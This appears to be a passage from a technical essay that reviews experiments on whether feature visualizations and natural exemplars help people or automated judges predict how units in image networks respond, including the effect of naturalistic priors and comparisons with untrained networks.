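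Natural exemplars may have had an unfair advantage, because the photographs in the question were also natural images with extreme activations. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how units behave on natural inputs. That is a good reason to prefer exemplars as a tool, but it doesn't show that participants understood the unit better. Someone can match one photograph of a bird on a branch to another without knowing whether the bird or the branch activates the unit.

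### Covering part of a photograph

The group's next experiment, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, removed most of this advantage by making both options from the same photograph. The researchers made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet unit and covered a 90-by-90-pixel square in each. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activates the unit more.

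This task should favour synthetic images if, as Olah and colleagues claimed, they separate what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it.

The researchers recruited 323 crowd workers and analysed five groups of 50, which differed in the reference images they saw. The first group saw nine synthetic images, the second saw nine natural exemplars, and the third saw five natural and four synthetic images. The fourth saw natural exemplars with everything blurred except the most important patch, and the fifth saw no reference images.

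Accuracy was 67% with synthetic images (68% in the abstract), between 66% and 67% with the other three kinds, and 60% without any references. The two lead authors, experts who understood the task, also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers.

Part of the 60% comes from guesses that don't depend on the particular unit. Always choosing the copy in which the square hides less contrast gives 63%, and so does always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible. With the synthetic images, people scored seven points higher than with no pictures and about four points higher than either rule.

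The squares were large, so the task could not measure whether people knew that a unit responds to an eye and not to the fur around it. Accuracy also tended to be higher when the two squares differed more in their effect on the activation, which suggests that some questions were nearly unanswerable. Synthetic images did no better than photographs on this task, where their supposed strength should have mattered, though a finer test might still reveal an advantage.

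Accuracy differed a lot between units. It was near or just above chance for most, high for a few, and clearly below chance for one. So trained networks seem to contain units whose visualizations systematically mislead people, but these were rare in this small sample.

### More networks and less extreme photographs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, again used the choice between two photographs, this time to test whether larger networks or more training data make units easier to predict. They tested nine networks, ranging in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images, others on 400 million. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 randomly chosen units, and 76,000 of these responses passed the quality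 checks.

When shown natural exemplars, people were right about 80% of the time, with little difference between networks. Larger networks and more training data did not help, and people did slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet. People were less accurate with synthetic images in every network that had them. The researchers made none for the two vision transformers because they found no method they trusted. If anything, synthetic images seemed less helpful for networks that classify images more accurately.

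This is some evidence against one version of the argument from training, that training makes visualizations informative simply by producing functions that generalise well. If it did, we would expect better classifiers to have more informative visualizations. Nine networks are too few to establish that better classifiers have less informative ones, and the networks differ in many ways besides accuracy. One of them, a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small adversarial changes to its input, had clearly more helpful synthetic images than the ordinary ResNet-50, although natural exemplars still helped more.

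The most important result came from a small change in which the researchers, for two networks, replaced the question photographs that had the most extreme activations with ones from the 99th percentile. The reference images stayed the same. A photograph at the 99th percentile is still near the top of the range, although about 12,800 photographs in a collection of 1.28 million activate the unit more strongly. With synthetic references, accuracy fell close to chance. With natural exemplars, it also fell sharply, and it fell further when the photographs came from the 95th and 85th percentiles. The researchers didn't test synthetic images at those two levels because the scores were already so low.

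Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel considered whether this change was unfair. If a unit responds to one thing at its highest activations and to something else at lower ones, visualizations of the first cannot help predict its response to the second. They found that the distribution of activations had a single smooth peak, with no separate bump at the high end, and concluded that the harder photographs probably reflect the same kind of behaviour as the most strongly activating ones. The check isn't conclusive, since a unit that responds strongly to cats and weakly to cars could also have a smooth distribution. In any case, someone who wants to predict the unit's activations needs to know about both responses.

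### What a correct choice shows

Choosing between two photographs is easier than even the least strict prediction in the impossibility theorems, because participants only have to rank the photographs.

High accuracy at the extremes is also compatible with almost any behaviour in between. If two units gave the same activations on the strongest 1% and the weakest 1% of photographs, they would get the same score in the original task, even if one rose steadily across the remaining 98% and the other varied with no visible pattern. For any given unit, most photographs that a network processes fall in that middle range. These experiments measure the informativeness I(x) from earlier only for a few very unusual images x, and the result at the 99th percentile suggests that it declines quickly for less extreme images.

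The 50% expected from guessing can also be the wrong baseline. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the task for two of the nine networks but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking of 50,000. These should give almost no information about what activates the unit, yet participants were right in 60.0% of 2,480 trials for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% of 1,840 trials for a vision transformer, both significantly above chance.

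The likely explanation is that participants worked by elimination. They could still see the weakly activating references, and a photograph that resembles those is probably the wrong answer. If the least activating images all show maize, a participant can reject the photograph of maize without knowing what the unit detects.

The correction changes which networks seem easier to understand. In the 2023 data, people did better on the ResNet-50 (83%) than on the transformer (80%). Colin and colleagues calculate a gain over each network's own baseline of 23 points for the ResNet-50 and 27 for the transformer. They ran this control only with natural images, so one can't simply subtract ten points from the scores for synthetic images.

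The single-image condition in the first experiment had no weakly activating references, so participants could not answer by elimination. Its 64% is therefore probably the best estimate of how much people could learn about a GoogLeNet unit from one synthetic image alone. That is clearly above chance, but it was measured on the easiest possible photographs.

### Units with a known feature

In all these tasks, nobody knows independently what the unit detects, so when a participant answers wrongly, the visualization may have been misleading or the photographs may have been confusing. Two other kinds of study avoid this problem by using features that the researchers can control.

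In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied GoogLeNet units whose visualizations show curved lines, each at its own orientation. Curves are easy to draw, so the researchers could generate artificial ones with many orientations and radii and measure each unit's responses, including those far from its peak. A unit's activation declined gradually as the curve turned away from the unit's preferred orientation, much as one would guess from its visualization.

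This is better evidence about intermediate activations than any of the choice tasks provide, because the predictions cover a range of inputs. But the researchers selected these units because they seemed to detect curves, so we can't infer from the study how common such predictable units are. The study also wasn't designed to compare predictions made with and without the synthetic picture. Someone who saw only photographs of curves at one orientation might have made the same predictions.

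The other approach is to plant a feature through the training data. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, trained a ResNet-50 for two further passes over ImageNet after altering a small share of the images or labels. They planted twelve associations, usually called trojans, each linking a trigger to an unrelated class. There were four triggers of each of three kinds:

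- **Patches.** The researchers pasted a small picture into some training images and changed their labels. A smiley emoji, for example, made the network answer "bullfrog".
- **Styles.** They redrew whole images in a texture such as elephant skin, which then led to the answer "ice cream".
- **Natural objects.** They only changed labels. Photographs that already contained a fork, for example, got the label "cicada".

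After this training, the patches and styles produced the planted answer in 82% to 100% of test images, and the natural objects did so in 31% to 43%. The researchers therefore knew of a dependence in the network that a user would have no reason to expect.

They then produced pictures with nine synthesis methods, several from feature visualization and others from research on attacking networks. For each trigger and method, they made 100 pictures and kept the ten that scored best on the method's own objective. A thousand people took part, 100 for each method and another 100 who saw the pictures from all nine. Each participant had to pick the true trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

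No single method got people above 50% on average, and none worked for the style triggers. Feature visualizations that store the image as a set of frequencies, as in the recipe of Olah and colleagues, showed no convincing success. Visualizations of the same output units did much better, and were among the best methods tested, when a small network drew the image and the optimiser adjusted that network's weights instead of the frequencies. What people could learn about a trained unit therefore depended heavily on how the optimiser constructed the image.

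A picture can miss a planted trigger because the output must still respond to its own class. The image that maximizes the bullfrog output may show a frog, the trigger emoji or a mixture of the two. If it shows only a frog, it is accurate about the maximum but omits the trigger, which the user could not have guessed from the class name.

Visualizing hidden units was less effective than visualizing the output. Casper and colleagues suggest that networks recognize a trigger through several units together and that most of the visualizations showed features unrelated to the trigger. The way they selected hidden units may also have weakened the results. They doubled each unit's activation in turn on ordinary validation photographs and kept the ten units that most increased the output for the target class. A unit that responds only to the emoji would be almost inactive on these photographs, so doubling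 its activation would change very little. The procedure could therefore have missed the units that mattered most for the patch triggers.

Of these studies, only this benchmark gives synthetic images a chance to show something that exemplars cannot. If a dataset has no photographs containing the emoji patch, exemplars from it cannot show the patch, but an optimiser could in principle draw it. However, twelve triggers are a small sample, and Casper and colleagues warn that networks tend to learn planted associations unusually strongly, so real flaws may be harder to find.

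### Replacing the human judge

Experiments on people are expensive. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) reports that the 2023 study cost about 12,000 dollars, and repeats it using a computed similarity between images instead of human judgement. The researchers used natural exemplars because synthetic images had consistently done worse with people.

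Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, developed the idea into a score for individual units. It relies on DreamSim, a model that rates how similar two images look and whose makers adjusted it to agree with human ratings. For a photograph q, the method computes

s(q) = mean similarity to the strongly activating references − mean similarity to the weakly activating references

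The method chooses the photograph with the larger s. For example, if the correct photograph has mean similarities of 0.6 and 0.3 to the two sets, and the other photograph has 0.35 and 0.4, their values of s are 0.3 and −0.05, so the method chooses correctly. A formula turns the difference between the two values of s into a probability of choosing correctly, and the score is the average of this probability over 20 pairs of photographs.

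This is a very simple decoder in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues. It uses neither the network's weights nor any theory of what units detect. On the units from the 2023 study, its scores correlated with human accuracy at 0.80. Noise in the human data would have limited even a perfect score to about 0.82. People in the original task may therefore have done little more than judge overall resemblance. The correlation does not prove this, but it is consistent with the concern about the bird and the branch.

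The researchers also used the score to predict which units people would find easy or hard. In GoogLeNet and in a ResNet-50, they picked the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, none of which people had seen before. The 236 new participants found the high-scoring units easier than randomly chosen ones and the low-scoring units harder. Geirhos and colleagues had said they knew of no way for an observer to tell in advance whether a unit would be predictable. Someone who can run the network on many photographs apparently can tell, at least for natural exemplars and extreme activations.

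Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel then used the score to examine more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Networks with better classification accuracy tended to have lower scores, which supports the suspicion from the nine-network study. The main analysis used natural exemplars, but an appendix also applies the score to feature visualizations.

### Prediction tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent tests often use a general-purpose AI model as the judge. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Lan and Lu, 2025) uses a simulator that receives an explanation of a neuron and predicts its activation, from 0 to 10, for each token, a small piece of text or image. GPT-4o did this for text but failed for images because it could not reliably tell where each piece of the image was, so a separate program that outlines objects handled the images. Such graded predictions are closer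 than a choice between extremes to what one would want for feature visualization, but the simulator worked from explanations and real examples, not from images synthesized to maximize a neuron's activation.

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.4 saw the 20 photographs that most activate a neuron, then sorted ten new ones into strongly and weakly activating. Five of these were the next strongest, and five were drawn at random from the weaker half. GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time over five trials with 100 neurons each. About 87% of the photographs it labeled as strongly activating were correct, but it missed about 30% of those that were strongly activating. The task was slightly more realistic than the original human one because the weak photographs were ordinary rather than the very weakest. However, the strong ones were still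 extreme, and the references were all natural photographs, not synthetic images.

Colin and colleagues asked participants to click where they expected a feature to be active in a new photograph, rather than choose between photographs. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers. On a scale where 50 is chance, typical scores ranged from 71 to 86 depending on the network. People felt most confident about the features of DINOv2, the network with the lowest score, which is a good reason not to rely on how understandable a picture feels. Every participant saw a synthetic visualization, nine natural exemplars and heatmaps of the active regions together, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the synthetic image contributed.

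In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test of what an artificial image adds to exemplars, also using features from sparse autoencoders. They turned one feature up or down in the network's internal description of a photograph, then used a separate decoder to convert the result back into an image, rather than searching for an image that maximizes the feature. These reconstructions show how a realistic picture changes when the feature changes. For example, turning up a feature linked to the pale tails of birds made the tail whiter.

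The judge, GPT-5.6-Terra, had to choose which of two new photographs activates the feature more. The researchers selected pairs that the network represents similarly overall but that differ strongly in the feature, so general resemblance was less useful than in the earlier tasks. They tested 1,000 features for each combination of dataset and network, with five pairs per feature. The table gives the accuracy in per cent for features of DINOv3, a recent vision transformer, on a collection of bird photographs and on ImageNet.

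| What the judge saw | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly activating photographs | 66.3 | 74.7 |
| The same, with reconstructions | 68.2 | 71.4 |
| Strongly and weakly activating photographs | 73.0 | 76.9 |
| The same, with reconstructions | 74.8 | 76.2 |

Across four datasets and two networks, adding reconstructions to both kinds of photograph raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points in seven of eight cases. With 5,000 pairs, each accuracy figure has a sampling error of about 0.6 points, so the smallest gains could be noise, but the overall pattern probably isn't. Weakly activating photographs helped much more. On the bird photographs, they added 6.7 points, compared with 1.9 for the reconstructions.

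These results do not apply directly to feature visualization, because a reconstruction stays close to a real photograph and shows a direction of change, whereas activation maximisation usually starts from noise and shows an end point. But they do suggest that artificial images might help when several properties tend to occur together and photographs alone leave it unclear which one matters. This is the case for birds and cars, where the reconstructions helped most consistently.

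### Which comparison each study makes

These studies tested different aspects of informativeness. The table shows whether each one compared having pictures with having none, and whether it compared synthetic images with natural exemplars.

| Study | Pictures against none | Synthetic against natural |
|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| The occlusion study of 2021 | Yes | Yes |
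| Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel | Against chance only | Yes |
| Cammarata and colleagues | No | No |
| Casper and colleagues | Against chance only | No, mainly synthesis methods against each other |
| Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel | Against chance only | Mainly natural exemplars |
| Xu and colleagues | No | No |
| *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* | Against chance only | No, natural exemplars only |
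| Colin and colleagues | Against uninformative references, and against chance | No, both shown together |
| Gu and colleagues | Against chance only | Reconstructions added to exemplars |

In the occlusion task, measuring the benefit of the visualizations against chance, instead of against the group without pictures, would have made it look more than twice as large as it was.

None of the experiments on people included the third comparison, between a trained network and a copy with random weights. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel came closest by using their automatic score to follow units during training. Much of the gain of about 14 points from a single synthetic image in GoogLeNet might therefore come from training, or it might come from the architecture, because even a random convolutional unit can prefer one colour or texture to another.

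## Visualizations as unusual inputs, and the priors added to correct them

When people had to choose between two photographs, natural exemplars helped them more than synthetic images did. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that a network may process synthetic images so differently from photographs that viewers learn little from them about how it handles photographs. If they are right, more natural-looking visualizations should be more informative. Several recent methods produce them, but what a viewer learns may come from the knowledge of natural images that the method added rather than from the trained unit.

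### How extreme a maximum can be

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, applied the technique to a brain encoder, a model trained to predict brain activity. TRIBE v2 takes what a video network computes from an input and predicts the response a brain scanner would measure at about 20,000 points on the cortex. They kept both networks fixed and, for each of seven brain regions, searched for still images that raised the region's predicted response relative to the rest of the cortex. One region was the fusiform face area, which in people responds more to faces than to other objects.

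The optimised image raised the predicted response of this region to 0.339, where 0 is the average. That is about four times the predicted response to a photograph of a face, which was 0.080. A line drawing of a face reached 0.039, and random noise −0.020. The comparison used only one photograph, so another face might have scored higher, and nobody measured how a real brain responds to the optimised image.

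Although the image was so extreme, all five random starts produced facial features such as eyes, nose ridges and mouth outlines, without help from any model of natural images. The researchers had only limited the search to coarse detail and shades of grey and applied a mild penalty. When they allowed colour, the response hardly changed (0.343), but the image gained a pink and teal tint and a layer of fine texture. Two images can therefore activate a target almost equally but look quite different, and the constraints on the search determine which one people see.

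The start with the highest response also did not clearly produce the most face-like image. For a region that responds to places, all five starts produced parallel straight lines, which Bladon and Bent declined to interpret as buildings or scenes. They already knew what each region responds to, but someone visualizing an unfamiliar unit has no such knowledge to correct a wrong guess.

### Two routes through one network

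Geirhos and colleagues first showed that a network can easily tell visualizations from photographs. They trained a small classifier on both kinds of image, including unfinished visualizations from every stage of the optimisation. It correctly classified 99.49% of held-out images, including visualizations of units left out of the training set.

They used this classifier to build what they call a fooling circuit. Suppose one unit responds to feathers and another to doughnuts. The circuit adds a unit that copies the feather unit whenever the classifier detects a photograph, and the doughnut unit whenever it detects a visualization. On photographs the new unit detects feathers, but activation maximisation produces an image of a doughnut. When the researchers fitted such circuits to all the output units of Inception-V1 (another name for GoogLeNet), its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1%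 to 68.7%.

Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce this exact circuit. But a weaker version could arise unintentionally if a network processed photographs mostly with some units and synthetic images mostly with others. A visualization would then reflect a pathway that the network rarely uses for photographs.

### The processing check

To look for such separate routes in an unmodified Inception-V1, Geirhos and colleagues visualized output units, because each one has a known class. They then recorded the activations throughout the network for photographs and visualizations, and compared three kinds of pairs:

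- two photographs of the same class, such as two cats
- two photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an aeroplane
- a photograph and a visualization of the same class

The measure of similarity was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two images put all the activations of a layer in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For each layer, the researchers rescaled the result:

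scaled similarity = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

Here s_same, s_diff and s_vis are the average correlations for the three kinds of pairs. If they were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.35, for example, the scaled similarity would be 0.25. A value of 1 means a cat visualization resembles cat photographs as much as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does.

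Inception-V1 has 138 layers and sub-layers, the largest with 802,816 activations. The researchers estimated that comparing all the photographs would take about 1,800 years, so they compared only a fraction of the possible pairs. They chose ten classes at random, made ten visualizations of each, and left out photographs that the network misclassified.

The scaled similarity stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, then rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity showed the same pattern. Some rise near the end is expected however the network processes the image, because the optimiser directly raises the class score. The low values in the middle are more surprising, since Olah and colleagues had described the units there as responding to parts of objects.

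The rescaling can exaggerate small differences. The researchers dropped a layer only if s_same and s_diff were less than 0.01 apart, so a layer with values of 0.32 and 0.30 would count as much as one with 0.6 and 0.3. They also smoothed the curve over seven neighbouring layers and did not test it for statistical significance. The overall pattern is probably sound, but a single layer's value means little.

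### Is unfamiliarity the explanation?

A reviewer asked whether visualizations fail the check only because they are off-distribution inputs. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recalculated s_same and s_diff with photographs from two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard networks are about 10 to 15% less accurate on it. NINCO contains only photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes.

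If unfamiliar images generally lost their similarity to each other, two NINCO photographs of the same kind of object should have been much less similar than two ImageNet photographs of the same class, but they were not. Except in the last few layers, the NINCO photographs also remained much more similar to each other than visualizations were to photographs. The researchers concluded that either unfamiliarity is not the cause or visualizations are far more unfamiliar than NINCO photographs.

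These controls compare unfamiliar photographs with each other, whereas the original check compares a visualization with familiar photographs. Two unusual images can closely resemble each other while both differ from ordinary ones. A closer control would compare photographs of cats with drawings or sculptures of cats, which are unfamiliar to the network but clearly show the same thing. If drawings also scored near 0 in the early layers, a low score would be a poor reason to distrust a visualization.

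### Can a picture fail the check and still be informative?

Geirhos and colleagues conclude from the result that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. This conclusion goes further than the check, which does not involve predicting activations.

Suppose a layer has ten units, and the score for "cat" depends only on the two that respond to fur and whiskers. The other eight respond to carpets, sofas and other things common in photographs of cats. A visualization showing just fur and whiskers would activate only the two units that matter. It could score poorly when compared with photographs of cats, which share many of the other activations, but it would show a person exactly what raises the "cat" score. Olah and colleagues claimed this advantage for optimised images.

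A visualization can also pass the check and still mislead the viewer, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. If every cow in the training data stands on grass, a unit may respond to the grass alone. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would then pass, while an accurate picture showing only grass would probably score lower.

A better version of the check would weight each activation by how much it affects the chosen unit. At present, hundreds of thousands of irrelevant activations can outweigh a few important ones. Low similarity in the middle layers is still a warning, because a picture that shows fur in a way the network recognises ought to activate at least some of the units that real fur activates. Testing whether people predict low-scoring units badly would show how serious the warning is.

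The experiment also covers only ten output units of one network, while researchers mostly visualize hidden units, which have fewer layers between them and the input. Pictures made for hidden channels of the same network did help people somewhat, at least with extreme photographs.

### Fixing the strength of each frequency

One way to make a visualization less unusual is to forbid patterns that photographs lack. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, each with a magnitude (how strong the wave is) and a phase (where its peaks and troughs fall). Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, applied the recipe of Olah and colleagues to a vision transformer and found that its images contained far more fine detail than photographs do. Their own method, MACO, sets every magnitude to its average over natural images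 and lets the optimiser change only the phases:

φ* = arg max E[f(τ(F⁻¹(r e^(iφ))))]

Here r holds the fixed magnitudes, φ holds the phases, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image. E is the average over random changes τ, which crop the image and add noise. The optimiser still maximises the activation, but it can no longer do so by adding static. Fel and colleagues left the phases free because people recognise objects mainly by phase.

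Six classifiers were tested on visualizations made for output units of three other networks. They recognised the intended class in 48% to 97% of the MACO images, depending on the networks, and in 20% to 64% of those from the older method. This makes it less likely that the images exploit a quirk of one network, but a classifier can recognise a typical goldfish even if the image doesn't show what is peculiar to the original unit.

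In the human study, 174 participants did the patch-covering task for output units of three networks. People who saw MACO images did significantly better than those who saw images from the older recipe. People who saw the older images did not do significantly better than those who saw none. The transformer was harder to predict than the two convolutional networks.

This is the best evidence that a mild prior can help people predict a unit's activations, but the study lacked a group that saw natural exemplars and a group that read only the name of the class. Someone who recognises a shark in the picture can guess that covering the shark will lower the activation, so MACO may have done better only because its sharks were easier to recognise.

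Making the images more natural also lowered their class scores. On one transformer, the full MACO method reached a score of 5.12. Removing the transparency mask (which fades unimportant areas), the random crops and the noise raised the score to 11.7, but made the images less natural. Fel and colleagues warn that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation.

### Matching the activations of real images

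*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts a new image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of about 50 reference images, rather than searching for the highest activation. For an output unit, the references are random training photographs of its class, and for a hidden unit they are the patches of photographs that activate it most.

Suppose a channel has activations at four positions, and that sorting each reference's activations from lowest to highest and then averaging across references gives 0, 0, 1 and 3. An image that repeats the same pattern everywhere might give 3 at all four positions. The method compares the sorted values, so the mean squared difference is (9 + 9 + 4 + 0)/4 = 5.5. An image with one 3, one 1 and two zeros has a difference of 0, wherever these values occur. The method therefore penalizes repetition but not misplaced parts,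 which may be why it has trouble with complex spatial arrangements.

For hidden units, VITAL first multiplies each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much that activation contributes to the chosen unit. Without this step, the grass that often surrounds birds would appear in the picture of a unit that responds only to beaks. The processing check could use the same kind of weighting.

Görgün and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 assigned the intended class to 99.9% of the VITAL images made for it, but to only 29.4% of the MACO images. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, recognised 66.6% of the VITAL images and 12.9% of the MACO images, compared with 69.1% of real photographs. MACO's scores here are much worse than the results in its original paper would suggest, though the networks and settings differed.

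Another of their measurements suggests that not every search produces the fourfold excess seen in the brain encoder. For 90 hidden units of the ResNet-50, they compared synthetic images with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. The synthetic image activated the unit more strongly than the photograph in about 56% of pairings with VITAL, but in only 31% with the older recipe and 26% with MACO, although the latter two methods explicitly seek a maximum.

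In the main human study, 58 people rated how well class visualizations matched a word and how well visualizations of hidden units matched strongly activating photographs. They also described class visualizations in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks, and descriptions of its images were closer to the true class name by more than 0.2 on the study's similarity scale. The hidden-unit rating is partly circular, however, because VITAL builds its images from the same kind of photographs that participants compared them with.

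In a second study, 42 people made predictions about nine hidden units. They were right in 95.2% of trials with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the older recipe. If each participant saw each unit with one method, as the design suggests, there were 126 answers per method, and VITAL led MACO by eight answers. The questions were probably very easy, since images from the older recipe had led to only 67% accuracy in the original covering task. No group answered without pictures, so we can't tell how much any of the methods helped.

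### Sampling instead of maximising

A single maximum can be unlike almost everything that activates a unit, as in the earlier example of the neuron whose best input is a flat grey square. Zhou and colleagues propose to describe a unit by a distribution of images instead. Let p be the distribution of natural images and s(x) the activation. They look for the distribution q that stays as close as possible to p while its average activation reaches a chosen level m:

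minimise KL(q‖p), subject to an average s(x) of at least m

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q departs from p. The solution multiplies the probability of each natural image by a factor that grows with its activation:

q(x) ∝ p(x) e^(βs(x))

where a higher m requires a larger β. Suppose that 90% of natural images have an activation of 0, 9.9% show dogs and have an activation of 3, and 0.1% show an odd texture and have an activation of 5. Activation maximisation always returns the texture. With β = 1, the new distribution consists of about 65% dogs, 30% inactive images and 5% texture, so a handful of samples would give a much better idea of what usually activates the unit.

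Because p is unknown in practice, Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, which has learned from many images to turn noise into a realistic picture in small steps. At each step, they adjust the picture to increase the feature's activation. They tested the method on 100 features from a convolutional network of the DINOv3 family, and tuned it and MACO to produce similar average activations (16.2 and 16.5).

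Four human raters and two AI models saw four pictures per feature without knowing which method had made them. They described what the pictures had in common and rated how clear it was from 1 to 4. The human raters gave the new method 2.92 on average and MACO 1.92. Descriptions of the new method's pictures also agreed somewhat more with each other. But no rater had to predict an activation, so the study shows that the pictures suggest a clearer idea, not that the idea is correct. For example, four clear pictures of dogs would score well even if the feature responded to the dogs' collars.

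None of the main experiments in these works includes the processing check. The closest result comes from Görgün and colleagues, who compared images of five dog breeds in a network's last hidden layer. VITAL images lay in the middle of the photographs of their breed, while images from the older method lay far from all photographs. The original check had already found higher similarity near the output, so this result doesn't show what happens in earlier layers. VITAL might well do better there too, but it optimises for similar activations, so a good score would partly reflect that objective.

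### The unit or the prior?

A visualization prior can improve predictions by making information about the unit easier to read or by supplying information unrelated to the unit's weights. How much unrelated information it can supply depends on what the prior contains.

| Method | Objective | What natural images contribute |
|---|---|---|
| MACO | Highest activation | One average strength per frequency, the same for every unit |
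| VITAL | Activations distributed as in the references | About 50 reference images, chosen separately for each unit |
| Zhou and colleagues | Higher average activation, close to natural images | A diffusion model, the same for every unit |

A prior that is the same for every unit can change what each picture appears to mean, even though it cannot by itself explain why two units have different pictures. Bladon and Bent point out that when researchers use a generative model, a face in the result may reflect what the generator learned about faces rather than what the target responds to. For example, if a unit responds to two dark spots above a line, a diffusion model may complete them into a face, and a viewer will wrongly think the unit needs a face to respond.

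Zhou and colleagues accept that their prior may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural ones that matter to the network. One of their experiments shows how strongly added guidance can shape a picture. They guided the diffusion model by both a feature's activation and how well the picture matched a fixed text. The activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, but the pictures came to show quite different things as the match with the text increased, so a strong activation evidently left much of the content undetermined.

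VITAL has the most serious confound because its references differ from unit to unit. Görgün and colleagues tested how much these references matter by adding photographs of other classes. With 5, 10 and 20 such photographs, CLIP's recognition rate fell from 66.6% to 61.0%, 56.2% and 47.3%, but the ResNet-50 still assigned the intended class to at least 99.8% of the images. Much of what made the images recognisable to CLIP therefore depended on the reference photographs.

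An experiment could separate the prior's contribution from the unit's by comparing each visualization with a substitute that contains the same prior but no information from the unit. For VITAL, one group of participants could see the finished image and another the reference photographs. For an output unit, the substitute could be a picture that a diffusion model makes from the class name alone. Both groups would predict the unit's activations on new photographs, preferably pairs that look alike but activate the unit differently. In the informativeness measure I(x), the prior and the references belong in K, what the user already knows, so only an improvement beyond them counts in favour of the visualization.

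Such a test should include units with a planted dependence, like the smiley emoji that made a network output "bullfrog". Clean photographs of bullfrogs contain no emoji, and neither do a diffusion model's images of bullfrogs, so an emoji in the visualization could only come from the trained network. But a strong prior might remove it. Fel and colleagues note that a picture may have to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal a misleading feature that a network has learned.

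## Trained and untrained networks compared

Even without training, a network's architecture can give structure to a visualization, much as a prior does. The architecture also seems to account for most of a network's preference for simple functions. Showing what training contributes therefore requires comparing the trained network with one that has random weights.

### Colour without learning

Even a very simple random unit can have an informative visualization. Take a channel in the first layer that covers 7 by 7 pixels, so that it has 49 weights each for red, green and blue. It slides over the image one pixel at a time, and we average its output over all positions, before any nonlinearity. Except near the border, the unit multiplies each pixel's red value by every one of the 49 red weights exactly once, and likewise for green and blue. Up to a constant, the average is therefore

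f(x) = W_R m_R + W_G m_G + W_B m_B

where W_R is the sum of the red weights, m_R is the average amount of red in the image, and so on. The unit's activation depends only on the average colour.

Suppose the random weights add up to 0.6 for red, −0.2 for green and 0.1 for blue. The image that produces the highest activation is magenta, with full red, full blue and no green. A photograph of a sunset with average colours (0.7, 0.4, 0.3) produces an activation of 0.37, and one of a forest with (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) produces 0.10. Someone who had seen the magenta image would probably pick the sunset as the photograph with the higher activation, and would be right, even though the unit is untrained.

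The result holds only roughly when there is a ReLU before the averaging, and deeper units are more complicated. But photographs vary a lot in overall colour, so the ones that activate a colour-sensitive unit most and least are easy to tell apart. Most experiments on people asked them to choose between two such extreme photographs, which makes the unit look highly predictable.

### Pictures from random weights

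He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016), in *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, asked whether the success of visualization depends on training at all. They used VGG-19, a convolutional network with 19 layers of weights, and drew the weights at random from a bell curve. Their first task was to reconstruct a photograph x₀ from the activations of one layer. If F(x) is the list of all those activations, the reconstruction is

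x* = arg min ‖F(x) − F(x₀)‖²

The search starts from white noise and adjusts the pixels until the layer's activations match those of the photograph.

The random network gave better reconstructions than the trained one. A photograph of a monkey was clearly recognisable in reconstructions from all 16 of the random network's convolutional layers, and its rough contours were visible in those from the first two of the three layers that follow. Reconstructions from the trained network's last pooling layer, which averages neighbouring activations, rarely showed even the contours. For one deep layer, the search produced a better image within 100 steps on the random network than in 2,000 on the trained one, and extending the trained network's search to 4,000 steps did not help.

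The main random network used by He and colleagues was not completely random, because they drew several sets of weights for each layer and kept the set that best reconstructed the monkey photograph. In a comparison on another photograph, however, purely random weights also gave smaller reconstruction errors than trained ones.

Kun He and colleagues also synthesised textures with an untrained, randomly weighted network by matching how strongly pairs of channels are active together. The results were almost indistinguishable from those of the trained network, which did slightly better only on neatly arranged patterns. Leon Gatys and colleagues had earlier tried this and got white noise. Kun He's group suspected that the earlier attempt had scaled the layers' contributions badly, so they calculated the scaling automatically. Settings chosen for a trained network can make an untrained control fail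 for reasons unrelated to learning.

He et al. concluded that if an untrained network allows the same visualization as a trained one, we learn about the architecture from it, not the training. I think this is right for the two methods they tested, but it doesn't apply to single units.

A reconstruction starts from the activations of a real photograph, so its content comes from the photograph. A good reconstruction shows only that the layer has kept information about the photograph.

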